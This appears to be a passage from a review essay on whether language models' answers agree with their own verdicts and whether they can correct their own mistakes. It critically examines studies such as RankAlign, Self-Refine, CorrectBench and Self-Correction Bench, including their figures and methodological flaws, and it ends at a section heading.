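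Google's small Gemma-2-2B model answers "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal. But when it completes "A poodle is a kind of", it gives "mammal" such a low probability that this example ranks 554th in the test set. Conversely, "fruit" is its most likely completion of a sentence about what kind of thing olives are, but it answers "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. Li and colleagues' method could detect the olive mismatch but would miss the poodle one, because the model would rarely generate "mammal" as an answer.

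On category questions like these, Gemma-2-2B's two scores had a correlation of 0.76, partly because both scores were higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The correlation was 0.55 among right answers alone and 0.45 among wrong answers alone. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, for which the researchers had only correct answers, the correlation was 0.19.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to make the two scores agree. Their method, RankAlign, takes two question-and-answer pairs at a time and trains the model to give a higher probability of "yes" to the pair with the higher generator score. This raised the correlation between the scores by an average of 0.32 across models and tasks. On the category questions, the correlation reached 0.94.

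The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as mild, which is true of the category questions but not of Gemma-2-2B on TriviaQA. There, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers the model approved fell from 64% to 40%. Its own answers also got worse, with the average score falling from 0.53 to 0.10 on a measure that gives 1 when the model ranks the correct answer first, 1/2 when it ranks it second, and so on. The Llama models the researchers trained lost little accuracy in answering trivia questions.

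RankAlign changes a model's verdicts to match its answers. The researchers also tried changing the answers to match the verdicts, but this raised the correlation less. They suggest that generator scores may be better calibrated, citing Kadavath and colleagues for the point that models are often well calibrated before developers train them to follow instructions.

A model can improve on one measure of consistency without improving on the other. Rodriguez and colleagues adapted Li and colleagues' method by training only on examples where both scores were above average or both were below. On the category questions, this lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.73.

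### Correcting for how common a phrase is

Correlating the raw scores also has a flaw, because a model may be much more likely to generate one correct answer than another, even though a good judge should approve both. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" both correctly name what happens when blood flow to the heart is suddenly blocked, but a model asked for the name will usually give the more common one. The same problem arises when a question has several different correct answers. Asked for an example of a noble gas, a model is far more likely to say helium than oganesson.

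Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, derive a correction for this. They imagine an ideal agent that is unsure which answers are correct but always acts on its beliefs. It gives only answers it believes are correct when asked for a correct answer, and only answers it believes are incorrect when asked for an incorrect one.

For any candidate answer, let V be the probability that the agent assigns to its being correct. Let a be the average probability of choosing this candidate when it is correct and the prompt asks for a correct answer. The agent never gives the candidate as a correct answer in the cases where it takes it to be incorrect, so the overall probability of giving it, G, is

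G = V × a

Now suppose the prompt asks for an incorrect answer. Let b be the average probability of choosing the candidate when it is incorrect. The overall probability of giving it, W, is

W = (1 − V) × b

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

V / (1 − V) = (G / W) × (b / a)

The left side is the odds of approving the candidate, and the validator score is the logarithm of those odds, log G − log W + log(b/a). Rodriguez and colleagues assume that a and b both mostly reflect how common the phrase is, so b/a is close to 1 and the last term is close to zero. The corrected generator score is then log G − log W. A rare phrase has a low probability under both prompts, so subtracting log W cancels the effect of its rarity.

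The table works this through with invented numbers. For simplicity, a and b are equal for each phrase.

| Candidate | V | a and b | G (asked for a correct answer) | W (asked for a wrong answer) | G/W | V/(1 − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.570 | 0.030 | 19 | 19 |
| Myocardial infarction | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 19 | 19 |
| Stroke | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.270 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

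The agent is equally confident in "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", but it is 30 times as likely to generate "heart attack". It is also more likely to generate "stroke", which it rates as probably wrong, than "myocardial infarction". Comparing G with the verdicts would make this perfectly consistent agent look inconsistent. After the correction, the two correct phrases have the same score and "stroke" scores far lower.

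The assumption that b/a is close to 1 looks doubtful. A question usually has few correct answers and many incorrect ones, so any particular wrong answer should have a small chance of being chosen, which makes b smaller than a. The correction can still work if b/a is about the same for every candidate answer to a question, because the ratio then adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change the scores' ranking or their correlation with the verdicts. The correction fails if b/a varies a lot between candidates, for example because models prefer certain kinds of wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate the ratio directly.

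They estimate W by asking the model for an incorrect answer and measuring the probability it gives to the candidate. As a substitute that takes less computation, they also use the probability of the candidate's wording without any question. They tried both methods on following instructions, writing Python code and naming members of a category.

The table shows the effect before any training. The first figure in each cell is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher generator score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 50% is chance. The second is the correlation between the generator and validator scores. The coding results come from a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model and the others from a 9-billion-parameter one.

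| Generator score | Instructions | Coding | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 57.5%, 0.16 | 65.7%, 0.34 | 66.9%, 0.32 |
| Corrected with a request for a wrong answer | 64.5%, 0.25 | 71.1%, 0.39 | 81.2%, 0.48 |
| Corrected with the wording alone | 81.0%, 0.44 | 72.9%, 0.22 | 77.7%, 0.50 |

The models had not changed, so part of the apparent inconsistency came from how the researchers measured it. However, the correction that needs fewer resources lowered the correlation in coding from 0.34 to 0.22, although the researchers write that both corrections raised it on every task.

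Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models in the opposite direction from RankAlign, to rank answers by corrected generator score in the same order as by validator score. They chose tasks on which the models judged better than they generated, and also used some labelled answers. In coding, the best version raised the larger Gemma model's correlation from 0.22 to 0.76. The probability that the model scored a correct program above an incorrect one rose from 73% to 94%, and its verdicts became more accurate. On category questions, the method did about as well as RankAlign.

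The correction contributed to these gains. When the researchers left it out of the training but kept it in the evaluation, the coding correlation reached only 0.60. Labels may matter just as much. For Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B, ordinary training on labelled coding answers separated correct from incorrect programs better than the new method did (94% against 89%). Because the study scored fixed sets of responses, it does not show whether a trained model gives more correct answers when someone asks it a question.

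### How people compare

People can be inconsistent too, so a consistency score means more with a human comparison. *The Generative AI Paradox* includes one, but its experiments score models against known correct answers, so they measure accuracy rather than whether a model agrees with its own answers.

The selective test used 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries and commonsense reasoning. Crowd workers rated responses written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the two models wrote better responses than people but was worse than people at picking the correct response from several options. Both models showed this pattern on 7 of these datasets.

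The human responses came from the original datasets, while newly recruited workers took the selection test. The figures therefore compare groups of people with models and do not show whether any one person can recognise the answers that person can produce.

On a summarising task, GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong options were plainly off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate in both conditions. Because a model's selection score depends heavily on the wrong options the experimenter supplies, it is hard to say how far a model's understanding lags behind its writing.

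In one of the interrogative tests, a model wrote an article to fit a given summary, then had to pick the summary that best fitted the article. Across these tests, the models often made mistakes, even on passages that people had checked and found correct. Crowd workers answered questions about the same passages more accurately, although they had not written them. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then said that the story mentioned only one design.

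This failure differs from a model rejecting its own answer. The story is in the prompt, so the model only has to read it correctly. These errors may therefore come from misreading the story more than from a conflict in the model's knowledge of the subject.

### Twelve tests on newer models

These studies mostly used models from 2023 or small open models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the newest from late 2025. Its questions came from five benchmarks, including tests of medicine, finance and general reasoning.

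The model first names a concept that a question depends on, such as Bayes' rule. It then produces something with a specified property, and a second prompt tests whether the model recognises that property. The researchers collected 3,951 such instances, covering 491 concepts. The 12 tests fall into three families.

- **Changes to multiple-choice questions** (two tests). The model rewrites a question so that a different option becomes correct, then solves its own version. It might change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?", leave the old options in place and add "none of the above". It passes if it then chooses the new option.
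- **Reasons** (four tests). The model writes an answer with a reason, in one of four combinations: both right, a right answer with a wrong reason, both wrong, or a right answer with an incomplete reason. It then has to confirm that the combination is the one it was asked to write.
- **Examples and properties** (six tests). The model might give an example of a concept and list its attributes, then say whether the example really has them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, among other things. It then denied that the line had all the listed attributes.

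Some tests are easier to pass by luck, so Mancoridis and Hitzig correct every score for chance. They subtract the agreement expected from guessing and divide by the most that a model could gain over guessing:

corrected score = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correcting for chance, perfect agreement scores 1, guessing scores 0, and less agreement than guessing gives a negative score. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "none of the above" in 77% of the cases where it should have. Guessing among five options would do so 20% of the time, so its corrected score is (0.77 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 0.71.

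Scores varied widely between tests. Averaged over the ten models, agreement was 0.91 for recognising that a list of attributes contained a false one, 0.89 for recognising valid examples, and −0.08 for recognising incomplete reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.00 on one of the tests of examples and properties and −0.48 on another. On the test of right answers with wrong reasons, GPT-4o scored 1.00 and the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05.

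These scores are based on only about 33 instances each on average, so small differences between models mean little. Individual results are fairly repeatable, though. When the researchers ran 200 instances five times each, on average 92% of an instance's runs gave its most common result.

According to Mancoridis and Hitzig, differences in accuracy on the original questions do not explain this variation. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the tests only when the model had answered the original question correctly. A failure therefore shows that a model can answer one question correctly and still respond inconsistently to closely related ones. But excluding the questions the model got wrong means that the scores do not represent the full range of questions, particularly the harder ones.

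A low score can also come from poor generation. GPT-5 was asked to give a correct diagnosis for a girl's knee pain with an incomplete reason. It cited her sports injury and symptoms but left out the imaging result, and then denied that the explanation was incomplete. The researchers count this as a failure to recognise missing information. But the explanation may still have been good enough to support the diagnosis, in which case GPT-5's verdict was reasonable and its mistake was failing to write an incomplete reason as instructed. GPT-5 may also have scored lower than GPT-4o on wrong reasons because the ones it wrote were subtler.

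A model that always said yes would also score a perfect 1.00 on all ten tests of reasons, examples and properties, a loophole that Li and colleagues had closed. The prompts are worded so that "yes" is the consistent reply, even when the model has to confirm that something is wrong. The chance correction doesn't account for this, because it assumes that guessing gives the consistent reply half the time. Only the two multiple-choice tests avoid the problem. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they need to separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

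### Consistency and clinical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig also examined whether more consistent models are more reliable. They used MedMistakes-Validated, a set of 215 physician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made in medical conversations. In one case, a patient's seizures had increased from about one a month to one or two a week. The model advised contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow", but the physicians judged that the patient needed specialist or emergency care the same day.

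The dataset records whether each model repeats each mistake when given the same kind of situation. Mancoridis and Hitzig grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as epilepsy and chest pain. If a mistake belonged to several concepts, they divided its weight equally among them. For each model and concept, they had three figures: the share of mistakes repeated, the average consistency score over the 12 tests, and the accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept.

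The regression covers 440 such pairs and estimates how the odds of repeating a mistake change with consistency, holding exam accuracy fixed. The coefficient on consistency was 1.116, so more consistent models repeated more mistakes. The odds roughly triple as consistency goes from chance level to perfect. A more typical difference of 0.21, one standard deviation, goes with odds about 26% higher. Higher exam accuracy went with fewer repeated mistakes.

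The 440 pairs behind this result are not independent, since many come from the same model and many share a concept. The p-value is below one in a million when the analysis allows only for shared concepts, but rises to 0.036 when it also allows for shared models. Even this more cautious calculation may understate the uncertainty because the effective sample is small: 440 pairs across 49 concepts could come from as few as nine models.

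The link disappeared within individual models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted the regression for each model's overall tendency to repeat mistakes, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). If a model is more consistent about epilepsy than about chest pain, this doesn't predict which topic it will repeat more mistakes on. The finding is therefore about differences between models, and could be caused by anything else that differs between them, such as how they were trained or how cautious they are.

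The result also depends heavily on one of the 12 tests. Without the test of incomplete reasons, the coefficient falls to 0.617, and p rises to 0.236 in the calculation that allows for shared models. Removing any one of three other tests also raises p above 0.05, but only to between 0.056 and 0.081. Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that many of the clinical mistakes were omissions, where the model gave broadly sensible advice but left out a warning or did not stress how urgent the problem was. But that makes the direction of the link more surprising, because a model scores well on the test of incomplete reasons by recognising that something is missing.

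A tendency to say yes could help explain the link between consistency and mistakes. A model with this tendency would score higher on consistency, and it might also be too ready to accept a patient's own account, for example that chest tightness is only anxiety. Mancoridis and Hitzig did not test this explanation. They stress that their data are observational and cannot show that consistency causes mistakes. They also stress that the 215 mistakes are a selected set and don't measure how often models go wrong in medical use. The results also don't show that making a given model more consistent would make it less safe. In Li and colleagues' training experiment, the first round made Alpaca-30B more consistent and more accurate.

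## Experiments in which a model tries to correct itself

A model that revises its own answers without an oracle can spoil right ones as well as fix wrong ones. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

Suppose 80% of a model's first answers are right and revision fixes 30% of the wrong ones. If revision also spoils 5% of the right answers, accuracy rises to 76% + 6% = 82%. If it spoils 10%, accuracy falls to 72% + 6% = 78%. Accuracy stays the same when h = f(1 − a)/a, where a is the initial accuracy, f is the fraction of wrong answers fixed, and h is the fraction of right answers spoiled. In this example, h would be 7.5%.

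Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this condition gets much harder to meet as models improve. A method with the same f and h can therefore raise a weak model's accuracy but lower a strong model's. At a starting accuracy of 75%, f has to be more than three times h. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times h, so a method that spoils over 5.3% of the right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

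*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends this calculation to repeated rounds, assuming that both rates stay constant. Accuracy then levels off at f/(f + h), where each round fixes as many answers as it spoils. In the example above, that is about 86% if h is 0.05 and 75% if h is 0.10.

Each rate is also the product of two probabilities. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) writes f as the chance of detecting a wrong answer times the chance of repairing it once detected, and h as the chance of a false alarm times the chance that the resulting revision breaks the answer. A model that detects 60% of its errors and repairs half of those has an f of 0.3. Better detection does not raise f if the model cannot repair the errors it detects. For example, a model that never learned a rare compound's identity may doubt its answer,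 but it will hardly ever produce the right one on a second try.

### The dispute over early results

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, comments that this is slow, and replaces the loop with the formula n(n + 1)/2. Across seven tasks, the method improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average. On the dialogue task with GPT-4, evaluators preferred the revised reply to the original 74.6% of the time.

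The gains in mathematics were close to zero. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT's from 74.8% to 75.0%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to trouble detecting errors, since ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the solutions. About a quarter of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, so if the 94% describes the same problems, ChatGPT flagged at most 24% of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than 5 points.

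Other papers from 2023 did report large gains in reasoning, notably for the methods RCI and Reflexion. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that both had relied on oracle feedback to stop the revision once an answer was right. Huang and colleagues ran the tests with and without this feedback. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | First answer | With oracle | One round, no oracle | Two rounds, no oracle |
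|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, multi-step trivia | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, multi-step trivia | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

None of the gains remained without the oracle. Even with it, the gains on the commonsense test are weak evidence of self-correction. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, two random guesses among the other four, without repeats, would find the right one half the time. Guessing this way would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the oracle, and GPT-4's to 91%, well above the 85.5% it reached.

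GPT-3.5's drop to 38.1% means that it abandoned at least about half of its right answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that a request to review the answer pushes the model towards another one. The wording of that request mattered a lot. On the maths test, Llama-2 fell from 62% to 43.5% after one round with one prompt, but only to 58% with another. But none of the three prompts they tried on Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo improved on the first answer.

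GPT-4's loss in maths is weaker evidence about its skill at repair, because it had very few errors to fix and many right answers it could spoil. It answered 191 of 200 questions correctly at first and 183 after one round. Reitich calculates that it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers and fixed anywhere from none to all of its nine wrong ones. With the oracle, it fixed four of the nine.

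Huang and colleagues objected to Self-Refine on different grounds, arguing that its first prompts were too weak. In one task, the model had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, and Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions from the feedback step into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision, and revising lowered that to 75.1%.

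In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed other studies and found both problems there too. They argue that a fair test must start from the best answer the model can give with the information available, and must not use known solutions. By this standard, no major study up to May 2024 had shown a model correcting itself in general tasks through prompting alone. They argue that feedback is the bottleneck, because models did improve their answers when they had reliable feedback, such as the results of running a program.

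They allow exceptions for tasks where checking is unusually easy. When asked to list politicians born in New York, the model can check each name separately. Writing a sentence with required words is another such task, so it is a poor guide to reasoning in general.

Kamoi and colleagues also ask whether revision beats other uses of the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues tested this for debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per maths question, debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

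### Finding an error and fixing it

If models fail to correct themselves mainly because they can't find their errors, telling a model where its error is should help. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle. In one solution, the model sorts four words alphabetically and leaves out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step. Human annotators marked the first wrong step for four kinds of puzzle and agreed almost perfectly. For the fifth, which involves matching brackets, a program did most of the marking.

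Five models then had to name the first wrong step or reply that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.87% accuracy when it judged each step in turn. PaLM 2, which had written the solutions, reached at most 24.65%.

To test whether PaLM 2 could correct an error whose location was known, the researchers had it rewrite the faulty step, with up to eight tries to produce something different, and then continue from there. For comparison, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

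| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

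Over all five puzzles, PaLM 2 fixed 26% of its wrong answers when given the true location of the error and 12% when given a random one. Knowing where the error was roughly doubled its success, but nearly three quarters of the wrong answers stayed wrong. Tyen and colleagues call the models' ability to correct "robust", which seems generous, although their procedure was deliberately simple and did not try to catch a second error later in the solution. The right answers that became wrong came from solutions that contained a faulty step.

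Tyen and colleagues show that the benefit of correction depends on the model's starting accuracy. With the rates for tracking swapped objects, a model that begins at 50% would rise to 68.6%, but one that begins at 99% would fall to 92.8%. They also simulated error-finders of varying accuracy. For most of the puzzles, gains outweighed losses once the finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 52.87% for GPT-4.

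*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's work even when they could see a reference solution, so not knowing the right answer cannot fully explain the difficulty. Correction may also be harder when the error is in the model's own message, and *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures the size of this effect.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

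*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error and correcting it. The study used 500 of the more complex problems from GSM8K, the grade-school maths set that Huang and colleagues used. Each model first solved the problems and then worked only on its own wrong solutions.

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
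|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at first | 66.4% | 70.4% | 94.0% |
| Wrong solutions | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Errors detected | 81.5% | 10.1% | 56.7% |
| Errors corrected, no hint | 26.8% | 29.1% | 16.7% |
| Errors corrected, with the model's own guess at the location | 15.5% | 12.8% | 26.7% |
| Errors corrected within three rounds | 67.9% | 60.8% | 20.0% |

The detection rates range from 10% to 82%, but they don't show which model was best at judging solutions. Every solution in the test was wrong, so GPT-3.5's high score could reflect a tendency to answer "incorrect". The study also can't show whether revising would have raised any model's overall accuracy, because it didn't measure how many right answers each model would have changed to wrong ones.

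Claude corrected 29.1% of its errors but detected only 10.1%, so it must have corrected some answers it had not rejected. Li tested detection and correction with separate prompts. The correction prompt asked the model to check each step, so Claude may have solved some problems again without deciding that its first solution was wrong.

Li's main claim is that the weaker models fixed a larger share of their errors because they make slips in calculation, while stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem. The difference in rates is uncertain. DeepSeek fixed 5 of its 30 errors, and three more corrections would have brought its rate level with GPT-3.5's. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models.

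The models also faced different errors. DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems, so its 30 errors probably came from the hardest ones. Any mistakes in the answer key would also make up a larger share of 30 errors than of 168. In CriticBench's oracle condition, where models corrected the same wrong answers, the order reversed, and GPT-4 fixed about twice as many as GPT-3.5. Those answers came mostly from other models, but the result suggests that stronger models are not generally worse at correcting errors.

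The evidence on types of error is weaker still. Setup and logic errors made up 77% of DeepSeek's errors, 63% of Claude's and 38% of GPT-3.5's. On Li's account, Claude's errors should have been harder to fix than GPT-3.5's, but Claude fixed a slightly larger share. The models also labelled their own errors, and apparently only some of them. DeepSeek's figures of 44%, 33% and 22% would fit a sample of nine errors but not all 30, since 13 out of 30 is 43% and 14 is 47%.

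A strong model's remaining errors are plausibly harder to fix simply because it has already avoided the easy ones. To show that they are a different kind of error, a study would need independent labels and a comparison on problems of equal difficulty.

In the paper's results, GPT-3.5 and Claude did worse with hints about the error's location, but DeepSeek did better, fixing 8 errors instead of 5. The paper incorrectly states that the hints hurt all three models. The hints were the models' own guesses, whereas Tyen and colleagues supplied true locations, so these results do not contradict theirs. Li did not report how often the guesses were right.

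### Comparing correction methods

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, compares 11 methods in a benchmark called CorrectBench. Some methods are intrinsic, such as Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to test its draft and then answers them. Others use external help, such as RARR, which searches the web for evidence and edits the answer to fit it. The researchers tested the methods on about 100 questions from each dataset. The table gives average accuracy over many models before correction, and the change in percentage points with each of five methods.

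| Test | Before | Chain-of-Verification (intrinsic) | Self-Refine (intrinsic) | Reflexion without tools (intrinsic) | Reflexion with tools (external) | RARR (external) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step trivia (HotpotQA) | 80.8 | +2.3 | +4.7 | −11.2 | +7.2 | +4.7 |
| Commonsense (CommonsenseQA) | 80.0 | −1.4 | +1.1 | −16.1 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 18.6 | +18.9 | +22.1 | +0.7 | +8.3 | +18.3 |
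| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 86.5 | +5.8 | +5.3 | −18.8 | +3.4 | +2.5 |
| Algebra (AQUA) | 61.2 | +9.9 | +8.2 | −12.9 | +7.0 | +5.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 75.1 | +4.2 | +6.7 | −10.1 | +6.2 | +7.7 |

External methods improved results more consistently, as Kamoi and colleagues would predict. The clearest example is Reflexion, which improved results on all six tests with its tools but made them much worse on five of the six without them. But Chain-of-Verification and Self-Refine also raised accuracy in mathematics, a gain Huang and colleagues did not find with the methods they tested.

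The largest gains, on GPQA, are the least convincing. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, yet the models averaged 18.6% before correction and one scored only 7.5%. Scores that far below chance suggest a problem other than scientific ignorance, perhaps answers in a form that the scoring could not read. A second pass could fix the form of the answers without correcting any reasoning.

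The researchers also found that, with Chain-of-Verification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 31.6% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.1% of its right ones on GPQA. On AQUA, it fixed 36.0% and spoiled 8.0%. The rates are nearly the same on both, but Claude's initial accuracy was 32.3% on GPQA and 81.3% on AQUA. By the accounting above, these rates would raise its GPQA score by 19 points and its AQUA score by only 0.2 points.

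Results for models with extra training in correction were mixed. On grade-school maths, one such method scored 15.6 points below the baseline and another 27.6 points above it. However, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* gives a single baseline for four different models, so part of any gain may come from a better starting model rather than the training.

Revision works somewhat better with more recent models. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several tasks without outside feedback. Pooled across models, accuracy rose on every task. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of wrong answers that revision fixed and the second is the share of right answers it made wrong, both calculated from the published counts. SAT is the general form of the 3-SAT puzzle that Saunders and colleagues used. The reasoning questions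 come from the BBEH benchmark and the expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | SAT | Reasoning, multiple choice | Expert questions, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50%, 6% | 12%, 35% | 10%, 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74%, 0% | 20%, 38% | 12%, 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68%, 1% | 11%, 8% | 17%, 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58%, 1% | 27%, 23% | 19%, 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100%, 0% | 25%, 3% | 16%, 27% |

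On SAT, the models fixed most of their errors and rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose from 11% to 13.5% because it had few right answers to begin with. That pattern looks more like guessing again than correction. In Codenames, a word game, the same model changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

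The results for DeepSeek V3.1 are stronger evidence of real correction. On BBEH questions without answer options, its accuracy rose from 35.3% to 47.0% after revision, and it changed only about 7% of its right answers to wrong ones. So Huang and colleagues' finding that revision without an oracle never helps reasoning no longer holds for every model and task. But Stav and colleagues compared revision only with the first answer, and did not test whether a majority vote over several fresh answers would have done as well.

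### Re-checking within one response

Extra rounds of revision did little to improve DeepSeek-V3's results in CorrectBench, and the researchers suggest that such models already correct themselves while they reason. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often this happens in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Another language model marked every point in the reasoning where a candidate answer appeared, and human reviewers accepted 94% of the marks they checked.

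The researchers call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer as it was, whether right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure understates the value of re-checking, because a model should confirm an answer that is right. The gain in accuracy is a better measure. For example, if 75% of the first answers were right, a gain of 3 points would mean that re-checking had removed 12% of the errors. Kang and colleagues also counted only what happened after the first complete answer, so when a model corrected itself partway through a calculation, they credited the correction to the first try.

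The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found something similar in Qwen3-8B, one of the same eight models. About 40% to 58% of its reflective steps only re-checked an earlier result rather than rethinking the approach, and the share was higher on easier problem sets.

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) analysed over a million reasoning traces for sudden changes of approach, which people have compared to "Aha!" moments. These changes were rare, did not become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy. But accuracy reliably rose when the researchers triggered a change of approach at points where the model was highly uncertain.

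## Experiments that change whose answer is being checked

When a model fails to correct an error, it may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or it may have that knowledge and not use it. Most correction experiments cannot distinguish these cases, because the error goes uncorrected in both. An experiment can separate them by keeping the error the same and changing who appears to have made it. If a model corrects an error in a user's message but leaves the same error in its own, it must have had the knowledge to correct it.

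### The same error in two messages

Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, designed *Self-Correction Bench* around this comparison. In one of its simplest items, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the wrong answer is 3. In the first condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In the second, the user's message contains only the question, and the experimenter puts the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply, as though the model had written it, and lets the model continue. In the published example, the model told the user that the answer was 2, not 3, but when the same words began its own reply, it stopped without correcting them.

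Tsui counts how often a model reaches the right final answer in each condition and calculates

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's message / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer for 80 of 100 errors when they appear in a user's message, but for only 20 when the same errors appear in its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. Because this is a ratio, a model with scores of only 8 and 2 also has a blind spot of 75%, although it mostly fails in both conditions.

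The errors come from three datasets. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as that the letter after A is C. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. PRM800K-SC has 448 maths solutions containing a language model's own errors. The table gives average accuracy for 14 open models, none of them reasoning models. The last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

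| Dataset | Error in user's message | Error in model's message | Error in model's message, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over the models and datasets, but the models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own message, while Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4%. Experimenters cannot write the start of the reply for most closed models, but they could for two Anthropic models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average blind spot of 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%.

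The two conditions differ in more than whose error it is. A user's message calls for a reply, but the model's own reply looks finished once it contains "The answer is 3", so the model may stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot vary the speaker's role and the position in the conversation separately, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship. A model can also reach the right answer despite the user's error by ignoring it and solving the problem from scratch, without finding the mistake.

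The tested models also did not write these errors themselves, so the experiment did not show that generating a token suppresses a model's ability to detect the error in it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) assumes this effect when it discusses the 64.5% figure and asks why the suppression would occur.

### What reduces the blind spot

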